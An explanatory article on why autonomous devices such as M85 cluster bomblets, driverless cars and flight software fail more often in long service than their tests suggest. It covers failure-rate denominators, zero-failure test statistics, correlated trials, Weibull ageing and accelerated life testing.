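# Why autonomous devices that pass their tests fail more often in long service

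## What a failure rate measures and how autonomous devices fail

The M85 is a submunition, one of the small explosive charges (also called bomblets) that a cluster munition scatters over its target. About 1% of M85s failed to explode on a Norwegian test range in 2006. Israel fired them in southern Lebanon the same year, and *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) found that about 10% had failed at the sites where the evidence allowed a firm count.

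An autonomous device is a machine that, once released, senses and acts without a human deciding each action. The earliest were simple automatic devices such as mines and bomblets, and later ones include loitering drones, driverless cars and robots that roam the ocean for months. Armies, companies and regulators usually accept such a device because of its low failure rate in tests. The device then spends years in service, often in large numbers and in places unlike the test site. Whether the rate still holds in service depends partly on what it measured.

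### Per use, per day or per lifetime

Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines failure as the loss of ability to perform as required. Someone therefore has to state what the device must do before counting its failures. Calculating a failure rate also requires choosing what to divide that count by.

Failure per demand is the fraction of times a device fails when it should act. This measure suits a fuze, which has to work once. It also suits an electrical relay whose spring may break when the relay switches, an example given in the international technical report ISO/TR 12489 (its definitions appear in *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary). The risk of such a break depends on the number of switchings and hardly at all on the hours between them.

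The hazard rate is the chance that a device which has not yet failed will fail in the next hour or day. The calculation excludes devices that have already failed. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may be different at the next.

Suppose 1,000 identical devices have a failure rate of 1%. If the rate is per demand and each device has to act once, about ten fail. If it is per device lifetime, about ten fail in all, however long they last. If it is per day and nobody repairs them, about ten fail on the first day, about 260 have failed after a month, and only about 25 still work after a year. "1% failure" could mean any of the three, so the figure needs a denominator.

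Safety engineers face the same ambiguity. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by level. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, works out what the second level requires. A function that rarely has to act must fail less than once in 100 demands, while one that works continuously must fail less than once in about 100 years. Applying the first limit to a device that acts once a day would allow a failure about every 100 days.

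A per-demand failure figure can also depend on how long a device has been waiting, because parts may fail silently and the failure comes to light only when the device has to act. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the standard's note that, for equipment that technicians check at intervals, the chance of failure on demand follows a saw-tooth curve, lowest just after a check and highest just before the next one. A mine in the ground or a bomblet inside a stored shell gets no such check, so its chance of failure keeps rising.

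### Failing to act, and acting when it should not

An autonomous device can fail to act when it should, as when a driverless car does not brake for a pedestrian. It can also act, or stay able to act, when it should not, as when the car brakes hard on an empty motorway. The definition of failure in IEC 61508 covers both, since it includes operation "in any way other than as required".

For safety systems, ISO/TR 12489 calls a failure "dangerous" if it impedes the safety action and "spurious" if it triggers an action at the wrong time. These labels suit a shutdown valve, for which doing nothing is usually the worst outcome, but they are misleading for a weapon. Most people would use "dangerous" for a mine that explodes under a farmer ten years after an army laid it, not for one that never explodes.

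For a device that nobody attends, the second direction of failure, an unwanted ability to act, generally matters more. A failure to act is over in a moment, and the people who released the device have some chance of noticing it, but an unwanted ability to act gives no sign of itself and lasts until someone removes it or the mechanism decays. The people who run into it are seldom the ones who put it there. King and colleagues record that in April 2007, months after the previous summer's war, a buried M85 killed a woman who disturbed it while working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata.

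That bomblet was a dud, a munition that was used but did not explode as intended and remains on the ground. A dud has already failed by not exploding on impact, and it may fail again by exploding later. A dud that never finished arming, the series of movements that makes a fuze ready to fire, is not much safer. King and colleagues cite tests in which forces comparable to those of rough handling or transport armed such bomblets, including M85s, and then set them off.

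Designers have two main remedies, self-destruct and self-deactivation. A self-destruct mechanism is meant to blow up a munition after a set time or after its main fuze fails. A self-deactivating munition is designed to stop working, usually when a battery runs out, but its explosive stays in place. Neither remedy removes all the danger. Residual risk is the danger that remains after a safety measure has taken effect or a clearance team has finished.

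A self-destruct mechanism also has to act on demand, so it too has a failure rate. On the M85, arming lights a slow-burning fuse that should fire the detonator 15 seconds later if the impact has not already done so. In the Norwegian trial, the main fuze worked so well on hard ground that only 35 of these backups were needed, and nine of them failed. A sample of 35 is too small to give a firm rate, but earlier Norwegian tests had also put the mechanism's reliability at only 70% to 80%.

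If a main fuze fails once in 100 uses, even a backup that fails one time in four would reduce the live bomblets left behind to one in 400, provided the two fail independently. The M85 does not get this full benefit, because its backup starts only if the bomblet arms and uses the same detonator as the main fuze. A jammed arming slide or a bad detonator therefore disables both systems. Most of the duds in the Norwegian trial had never armed, so their backups never started.

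### Random, systematic and common-cause failures

Nobody can predict a random failure in a particular device, such as a spring breaking or a tired operator skipping a step, but the rate of such failures across many devices may be steady enough to calculate with. Most reliability calculations assume failures of this kind.

A systematic failure comes from a design or software fault and recurs in every copy of the device whenever the same conditions arise. An engineer can reproduce it by deliberately applying those conditions (Electropedia's *systematic failure*, 2015). Replacing the failed unit with another of the same design does not prevent the failure from recurring. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its wording from IEC 61508, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or another relevant factor can eliminate the failure.

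*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software can have a failure rate even though IEC 61508 treats every software failure as systematic. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on that input, but the inputs may arrive by chance, and then the failures do too. This seems right, and it complicates testing, because a program's failure rate depends on its surroundings as well as its code. If a program mishandles one rare pattern of sensor readings, its failure rate is zero on a test site where the pattern never occurs, but every copy of the same code will fail daily in a city where the pattern occurs every day.

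A common-cause failure is the failure of many devices at once from a shared cause, such as a heat wave, a bad batch of detonators or a faulty update. The term also applies to several parts inside one device. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) limits the term to items that would otherwise be considered independent, and adds that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The M85 is a small example, because its two fuzing systems share a detonator.

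An average failure rate can hide this kind of failure. Two fleets of 1,000 driverless cars could both average ten breakdowns a day. In the first, ten cars break down on a typical day, each for its own reason. In the second, every car runs perfectly for 99 days and then they all stop on the hundredth. A city could live with the first fleet much more easily. The categories also overlap. For example, a software fault that stops every car at midnight on a particular date is both systematic and common-cause.

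### How the hazard rate changes over a life

New devices often fail at a high rate that falls quickly. According to NIST, this early period typically lasts from several weeks to a few months. The rate then levels off and stays roughly constant, ideally for most of the useful life. If the devices remain in use long enough, the rate climbs again as they wear out. Engineers call the plot of failure rate against age the bathtub curve because it looks like a bathtub seen from the side.

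IEEE's overview *Failure Rate* links each phase of the bathtub curve to its usual causes. Early failures come from manufacturing defects and assembly errors, and the rate falls as the weak units fail. In the middle phase, outside stresses and unforeseen events cause most failures. Late failures come mainly from fatigue, corrosion and the slow decay of materials. ANU's *The Bathtub Curve* calls this pattern a rule of thumb, and it is little more than that, since some products do not follow it and software does not physically wear out.

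A failure rate may also fall because people find and correct faults, which is called reliability growth. This differs from the early drop in the bathtub curve, which would happen even without repairs because weak units fail first and leave the stronger ones in service. Reliability growth needs someone who receives reports of failures and can change the devices. The operator of a driverless fleet may be able to do both, but an army that has scattered bomblets over a hillside cannot change the ones already there.

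The failure rate a test measures depends heavily on where the test falls on the curve. In an example from NIST, about 30% of a type of car fuel pump that wears with use fail within five years. On the same assumptions, only about 3% fail in the first year, while nearly 10% of the pumps that reach the fifth year fail during it. An engineer who tested new pumps for a year and assumed that the rate would hold would predict about 15% failures over five years, half the true number, even though the test measured new pumps accurately. NIST therefore distinguishes quality, which describes a product at the start of its life, from reliability, which describes how it performs over the time that follows.

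Munitions complicate this picture because they may sit in a depot for decades, aging without anyone seeing a failure, and then work or fail within seconds. King and colleagues point out that slow-burning delay elements, the type used in the M85's self-destruct, tend to deteriorate faster than other components. An old bomblet may therefore lose its self-destruct backup before it loses its main fuze.

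### Five sources of the gap between test and field

*Systematic Failures and Proability* (Schäbe, 2025) starts from a textbook definition of reliability as the probability that an item performs its function under given conditions for a stated time. A test result therefore applies only to those conditions and that time, even when people quote it without mentioning them. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the safety level that a maker can claim from design work and tests before installation from the level that operating experience later confirms. Five things can make the two levels differ: too little testing, unrepresentative conditions, physical ageing, obsolete software and changed surroundings.

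Even honest testers with large budgets can test too little. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the testers see, and better devices produce fewer, which makes it harder to prove that they are good. NIST remarks that a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of 1,000 fail.

A test in unrepresentative conditions can give a misleading failure rate, no matter how many devices it includes. The Norwegian range had a flat surface of hard gravel, which is close to ideal for a fuze triggered by impact. Mud, snow and thick vegetation cushion the impact. Testing more bomblets on the gravel would have made the estimate for that surface more precise, but it would not have shown how often they fail on softer ground.

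In long service, devices physically age past the part of the bathtub curve that the test covered. Engineers try to speed up ageing by running parts at high temperature or voltage, but they need a model to relate the results to ordinary use, and different kinds of failure speed up by different amounts. King and colleagues quote Leon Springer of the US Army's fuze management office, who told a 2007 expert meeting that no test can adequately substitute for actual ageing.

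Software can become obsolete even though it does not corrode. Programmers write it with assumptions about dates, hardware, neighbouring systems and the range of values a sensor will deliver, and the code does not change when those assumptions stop being true. The resulting failures are systematic, so they can appear in every copy at once.

Changes in its surroundings can affect a device even when its parts and software are as good as new. Drift is a change over time in the conditions or data a device encounters, away from those it was built and tested for. For example, a city repaints its road markings, or plants grow over a sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand list changes in operating or environmental conditions among the reasons to analyse and verify a safety system again during its working life. But a change can prompt a new analysis only if somebody notices it, which is less likely when the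 device works alone.

These five sources alter the failure rate itself, or people's knowledge of it. The number of failures also depends on exposure, which is the number of devices multiplied by the time each one serves, the distance it covers or the number of demands it meets. A car that has one serious failure every ten million kilometres and drives 20,000 kilometres a year would have one about every 500 years. A fleet of 5,000 such cars would have ten a year. King and colleagues make the same calculation for southern Lebanon, where reports put the number of bomblets of all types at around four million. If every type had achieved the 1% failure rate that makers and armies claimed for the best of them, there would still have been about 40,000 duds on the ground.

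## How much a successful test can prove

Suppose a device has the same unknown chance p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A device that fails one time in 100 gets through 100 trials without a failure about 37% of the time, so passing all 100 is weak evidence that a device's failure rate is below 1%.

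When a device passes all n of its trials, statisticians usually calculate how high its failure rate per trial, p, could be before a clean run became unlikely, which by convention means a 5% chance. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

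The exact equation requires 299 trials without a failure to support a claim of "below 1%", and about 30,000 to support "below 0.01%". More trials are needed if any fail. King and colleagues give a sample-size table for bomblets in which a claim of "below 1%" takes 473 trials with one failure, 628 with two and 773 with three. They suggest that a tester who sees a failure can continue to the next number in the table. This is a little too lenient, because each extension gives a bad device another chance to pass. A bomblet with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing at 299 trials, but about a 7.6% chance if the tester may extend the test once.

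Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence", in the classical sense, means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% chance that the device meets the bound, although King and colleagues describe it in roughly that way. Suppose nine in ten designs fail on average once in 100 trials and the tenth never fails. About 31% of the designs that complete 299 trials without failure will still be bad ones, because so many of the designs tested were bad.

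### A month-long test of an imagined device

Testing for a device that mostly waits is naturally measured in device-days. Suppose a device should activate only when a certain kind of target comes near, and its true rate of wrongful activation, which nobody knows, is 1 in 100,000 per device-day. The maker puts 100 of them in a field for 30 days, which gives 3,000 device-days. There is about a 97% chance that the test will produce no wrongful activations. If it produces none, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 per device-day. That limit is 100 times the true rate.

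The claim is correct, but a device that activated wrongly once in 10,000 device-days would still have about a 74% chance of a clean month. The test therefore does little to distinguish the two devices, even though one would activate wrongly ten times as often as the other in service.

Supporting the true rate of 1 in 100,000 per device-day would take 300,000 device-days with no wrongful activations. That is 100 devices for more than eight years, or 10,000 devices for a month. A device with that rate would probably fail the test, because it would produce three wrongful activations on average and have only about a 1 in 20 chance of producing none. To have a good chance of passing, a device needs a much lower rate than the one claimed. At 1 in a million, it would pass about 74% of the time.

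### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced this arithmetic decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if 1,000 aircraft met this requirement, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

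In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

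One way around this might be to find faults, fix them and project the improvement from the trend. Butler and Finelli try this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight target after 23 fixes. But the last of those 23 faults would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

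Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In their data from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

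Redundancy looks more promising, but it is difficult to show that redundant programs fail independently. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that if joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being hard for everyone, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely.

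Littlewood and Strigini also derive a formula for the chance that a system will keep running without failure after a clean test. For an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the system, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of lasting as long again is therefore 50%, and a system that has run cleanly for a month has only about an 8% chance of running cleanly for the next year. Starting with no useful opinion is a harsh assumption, since most engineers would claim to know more about their own product, but the formula is a fair measure of how little the test contributes by itself.

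Driverless cars are judged against human drivers. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) use the equivalent of the 3/n rule to calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because the testers would need to see about 96 deaths.

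In the same study, less severe events require fewer test miles. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without such an event would be enough to show that autonomous cars match those rates. The 100-car fleet could cover the distance for injuries in about two months. A company could therefore have good evidence about crashes but almost none about deaths, and it would have to argue separately that cars that crash less also kill fewer people.

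How far the impossibility arguments apply depends on the device. Butler and Finelli concede that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could demonstrate even their flight target. They regard such systems as outside the real-time class they are writing about. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubts are then whether the simulation gives the software realistic inputs and whether the program that checks the answers is itself correct. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that other writers credit them with a fixed numerical limit they never proposed.

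Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the older papers. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" is routine for a device that testers can try 299 times, but supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours for a flight-control program is much harder.

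### Using what engineers know beforehand

The 3/n rule uses only the test results. An engineer may also have good reasons to trust a device before it runs, and Bayesian statistics can include them. An assessor first describes how likely each possible failure rate seems, which statisticians call a prior, and then revises it using the test results. But when the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can justify in full.

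Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also states a floor, a rate that no car could beat because tyres burst and engines fail. Many different priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence after the test. For a clean test of n miles and a claimed rate p, the worst case places all the good possibilities exactly at the goal and all the bad ones only just above p. The resulting confidence in the claim is

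θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The effect of an assessor's starting confidence is easier to see in odds. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, the test must raise those odds to 19 to 1, slightly more than double. For the claim that the cars are as safe as human drivers, this takes 69 million clean miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which the test must multiply by 171. That takes 476 million miles, more than the classical method requires without a prior.

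Suppose the maker of the imagined device is 90% confident, before any test, that its rate of wrongful activation is no higher than 1 in a million per device-day. By the same formula, the maker would then need about 83,000 device-days without a wrongful activation, instead of 300,000, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The 3,000 device-days the maker actually ran raise the confidence only from 90% to 90.2%.

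A great deal therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify more thoroughly than the machine-learning software that drives. They also suggest considering how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that this kind of evidence accumulates slowly. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and there are no other grounds for judging it, their formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. A company would need eight successes to have 90% confidence in its ninth product. The ninth would have to resemble the others, and the company would have to know that the first eight really met their targets, which is the same problem it faces with the ninth.

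The method also cannot support a claim better than the engineering goal, however many miles the vehicles drive without failures, because the assessor gave no reason to believe they are safer than that. Failures sharply increase the mileage it requires. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a fleet has had 43 deaths, and its operator must show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. This would take about 5 billion miles under RAND's classical calculation and about 79 billion under theirs.

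*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how missing detail in operating records affects the assessment of a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference to the assessment while the monitor has no failures on record, but it can make a very large difference after a single failure.

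An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred can regain the lost confidence after enough further clean decisions. This may not be possible if the log shows that the failure was a false alarm. A sceptical assessor may have believed beforehand that a good monitor fails only rarely, and only by missing a danger. For that assessor, one false alarm proves that the monitor is not good, and no later success can restore confidence. The outcome is less extreme if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure. The numbers in the paper are illustrative and do not come from a real car, but the direction of the error is important because the less detailed log supported the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor used it cautiously.

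Salako and Muhammad also describe an approach, which they credit to Bishop and colleagues, for putting devices into service without first testing them for decades. A company starts with a small deployment and expands it as the devices build up a record of safe operation, which keeps the risk lowest when there is the least evidence. This suits a fleet that its operator can monitor and recall, but it would be of little use for a munition that an army stores for 20 years and then fires by the thousand.

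### When trials are not independent

These calculations all multiply probabilities together, which is valid only if the trials are independent. In the Norwegian M85 trial, the 9,408 bomblets came from only 192 artillery shells, 49 to a shell. Bomblets from the same shell are fired from the same gun with the same charge, which affects how fast the shell spins, and King and colleagues report that faster spin produces more duds. The bomblets can also collide as they leave the shell or be damaged when a neighbour explodes. So if one bomblet fails, the others from its shell are more likely to have failed too.

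Seven shells hold 343 bomblets, more than the 299 needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. But in the extreme case where all the bomblets in a shell always worked or failed together, firing seven shells would amount to seven trials, and a test with no failures would support only a claim that the rate is below 35%.

Real bomblets from the same shell are much less closely correlated than that, but even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. To account for it, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With 49 bomblets to a shell and a correlation of only 0.05, the 9,408 bomblets would provide about as much information as 2,800 independent ones. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and to estimate the real correlation an analyst would need the number of duds from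 each shell, not just the total.

Test results can also be correlated because the trials share a time and place. Suppose all of the device's wrongful activations happen during a type of thunderstorm that occurs about once a year, and each storm sets off about one device in 270. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000 per device-day. The maker now tests 10,000 devices at one site for a month, which gives the 300,000 device-days that the 3/n rule requires. If activations were independent, the test would have a 5% chance of recording no wrongful activations. Here the chance is about 92%, because the test covers only one month of weather and there is usually no such storm in a given month.

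Driving software has a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second while one pedestrian crosses makes many decisions about only one pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is "only approximate, at best" for such decisions, and recommend checking how much a claim changes when the assumption is weakened. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) builds possible correlation into the conservative method. In its calculations, consecutive failures require more further testing than the same number of failures spread out. That seems reasonable, since a run of failures suggests that the cause of the first was still present.

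### When the device or the conditions change

A test result applies only to the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that, to support a reliability claim about software, testers must use the same version that the claim is about. Driverless car companies update their cars constantly, so under a strict reading of this rule, each update would reset the count of failure-free miles to zero.

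Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from an old version still counts for a new one. Suppose a car has covered 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim of human-level safety, and the company then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million new miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is well over twice what the original car needed, because the original assessment began with 90% confidence that the car met a very demanding goal, while the new one begins with only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

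Zhao and colleagues apply the same figures to an unchanged car that moves to a new city. A device can therefore lose much of the evidence for its failure rate when only its environment changes. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's failure rate from one environment to another, because nobody could say how to measure the "stress" that an environment places on software.

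A larger sample does not help when the test ground differs from the ground in use, as with the Norwegian gravel range. Suppose a bomblet fails 1% of the time on hard ground and 10% of the time on soft ground, and half of those fired in a war land on each. The failure rate in the war will be 5.5%. Tests on hard ground will put the rate at about 1%, with a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points for 300 bomblets and 0.1 for 30,000. Both estimates are about 4.5 points too low, but anyone who looks only at the margin of error will trust the larger test more.

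The remedy is to test in each condition that matters, which multiplies the number of trials. *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014) describes a US law that allows the transfer of cluster munitions only if they leave no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". If a tester read this as 1% in each environment and chose four kinds of ground, the 3/n rule would require about 1,200 independent trials with no failures. Testing 20-year-old submunitions as well as new ones would double that, and would require stock that had already been stored for 20 years.

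## How failures add up over years and across many devices

The imagined device from the month-long test had a true wrongful activation rate of 1 in 100,000 per day, so the 100 copies tested had about a 97% chance of finishing the month without a wrongful activation. If a buyer leaves 10,000 of these devices in the field for five years (1,826 days) and the rate stays the same, about 181 of them will activate wrongly.

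If a device has a constant hazard rate of h per day, its chance of lasting t days without failing is exp(−ht), so its chance of failing within that time is 1 − exp(−ht). At a rate of 0.00001 per day over five years (1,826 days), ht is 0.01826 and the chance of failure is 1.81%, or about one device in 55. Among 10,000 devices, we would expect about 181 to fail at least once.

When ht is small, 1 − exp(−ht) is close to ht, so the expected number of failures is roughly devices × time × rate. This shortcut gives 183, which is slightly too many because it keeps counting devices after they have failed. Counting them again is correct for a car that brakes for no reason and then drives on, because it can fail again, but not for a mine that has exploded. The shortcut works well while ht is below about 0.1. At ht = 1, it gives as many failures as there are devices, although about 37% of the devices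 would still be working.

The five years of service amount to 18.26 million device-days, over 6,000 times as many as the test. A single device would run for about 274 years on average before activating wrongly, but with 10,000 in the field, the first wrongful activation would come after ten days on average. To expect no more than one across the whole fleet in five years, the maker would need a rate of about one per 18 million device-days. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 55 million device-days without a wrongful activation.

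### When the hazard changes with age

So far the hazard has been constant. If it changes over time, an engineer has to add up the hazards for each day a device has been in service. The total is the cumulative hazard, H(t), and NIST gives the chance that a device has failed by time t as 1 − exp(−H(t)). With a constant hazard h, H(t) is ht. The cumulative hazard is not a probability and can exceed 1. When it equals 1, about 63% of the devices have failed.

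The most widely used model of a changing hazard is the Weibull distribution, in which

H(t) = (t/η)^k.

The constant η (eta) is the characteristic life, the age at which 63% of the devices have failed. The constant k, the shape, determines how the hazard changes with age, because the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is below 1, the hazard falls with age. Teaching material from the University at Buffalo gives semiconductor chips as a common example. If k equals 1, the hazard is constant. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for NIST's car fuel pumps, which have a k of 1.5. At k = 2, the hazard doubles whenever the age doubles.

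The Weibull model has some basis in theory. NIST explains that it can describe a device that has many competing ways to fail and breaks down as soon as the first of them reaches its limit. But engineers also use the model simply because it is flexible enough to fit most data, and a good fit to one month of data is a weak reason to trust the curve for five years.

A second kind of device, with k = 2, has the same cumulative hazard of 0.0003 at day 30 as the imagined device if η is about 1,732 days. In the maker's test, 100 devices of either kind would average 0.03 failures, with a 97% chance of none. By day 1,826 the cumulative hazard of the k = 2 devices has reached 1.11, so about 67% of them have failed, compared with 1.8% of the first kind.

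The table gives the expected number of failures among 10,000 devices for several values of k, all with the same cumulative hazard at day 30.

| Shape k | Hazard | By day 30 | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| 1 | constant | 3 | 36 | 181 |
| 1.5 | rising | 3 | 127 | 1,328 |
| 2 | rising | 3 | 434 | 6,709 |
| 3 | rising | 3 | 4,174 | 10,000 |

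Even a month-long test of all 10,000 devices would do little to show which row is right, because it would produce about three failures in every case. Only their timing would differ. The failures would happen on day 15 on average if k is 1 and on day 20 if k is 2, and three failures are too few to tell these averages apart.

A longer test of fewer devices would be much more likely to reveal a hazard that rises with age. Suppose the maker has 36,500 device-days for testing. Testing about 1,217 devices for 30 days gives a 69% chance of no failures, whether k is 1 or 2. Testing 100 devices for a year gives the same 69% chance if k is 1, but only about a 1% chance if k is 2. Device-days are therefore interchangeable only when the hazard is constant. The claim that testing 10,000 devices for a month is as good as testing 100 devices for eight years depends on that assumption, which the maker cannot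 check with a month-long test.

Even a one-year test might be too short. NIST describes a version of the Weibull distribution with a waiting period during which no failure can happen. If a seal takes two years to perish and the parts behind it start to corrode only after that, no device will fail from corrosion in a one-year test, however many are tested.

### Accelerated life testing

Makers rarely have years for testing. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose schedule may allow eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers therefore run accelerated life tests, which make parts fail sooner than they normally would, and calculate from the results how long the parts should last in ordinary use.

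If a part wears out through use, engineers can speed up the wear in a test by using it more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, its median life would be roughly ten months, assuming each load causes the same wear. This method is less useful for a device that mostly sits idle, because its parts can corrode or decay even when it isn't used. Engineers usually heat the parts to speed up that kind of ageing.

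The Arrhenius rule, named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius, describes how the rate of a simple chemical reaction rises with temperature. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) lists it as one of the two most common models for accelerated tests. It gives an acceleration factor, which is the number of days of ordinary ageing that one day in the oven represents:

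acceleration factor = exp[11,605 × E × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

The two temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). E is the activation energy in electronvolts, roughly the energy barrier the reaction has to overcome. The tester can measure the temperatures, but E depends on the materials and the way the part fails, and a small error in E has a large effect on the factor. In an example from NIST, ordinary use is at 25 °C and the test is at 125 °C. The factor is 133 if E is 0.5 and 17,597 if E is 1.0, so a month in the oven represents 11 years of ordinary ageing at the lower value of E and nearly 1,500 years at the higher.

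The uncertainty is large even when engineers know the product. Escobar and Meeker describe an electrical power element for use at 50 °C, for which experience suggested an E between 0.4 and 0.6. With that range of E, the factor for a test at 120 °C would be between 12.9 and 46.4. Suppose that five of 100 elements fail in 30 days at 120 °C and that their k is 2. About 68% of the elements would then fail within five years of use at 50 °C if the factor were 12.9, and about 8% if it were 46.4.

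The calculation also assumes that heat causes the same failures as ordinary use, only sooner. NIST points out that if so, k should be the same at every test temperature, which gives testers a partial check. But the check works only at temperatures high enough to produce failures. Escobar and Meeker discuss a test of an electronic device in which 14 of 15 units failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C, and none of 30 at 10 °C, the device's normal operating temperature. The estimate for ordinary use therefore came from extending a line drawn through the hotter results.

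Too much heat can cause failures that would never happen in service. Escobar and Meeker report a study of light-emitting diodes in which a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in ordinary use. *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (2024) describes a test in which engineers kept the temperature at or below 250 °C to avoid this problem.

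An accelerated test is worse for safety when it hides a failure that will happen in service. Suppose two chemical reactions can each destroy a part, one with an E of 1.0 and the other with an E of 0.3. At 125 °C, the first destroys the part in a month and the second would take a little over three months, so the tester sees only failures from the first. The tester multiplies that month by 17,597 and predicts a life of nearly 1,500 years at 25 °C. But heat speeds up the second reaction only about 19 times, so at 25 °C it will destroy the part in about five years.

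Repeated warming and cooling causes damage that steady heat does not, because materials expand and contract until they crack. In the usual model of this damage, the Coffin–Manson relationship, doubling the temperature swing cuts the number of cycles to failure to about a quarter. A device left outdoors for five years goes through 1,826 cycles of day and night. An oven at a constant 125 °C does not reproduce these cycles, but testers can run a separate test that varies the temperature.

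The reasonable limit on acceleration is partly a matter of judgment. Escobar and Meeker cite Evans, who accepted factors of about 10 but thought that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Fitting the imagined device's five years into its 30-day test would take a factor of 61. At a factor of 10, the test would last six months.

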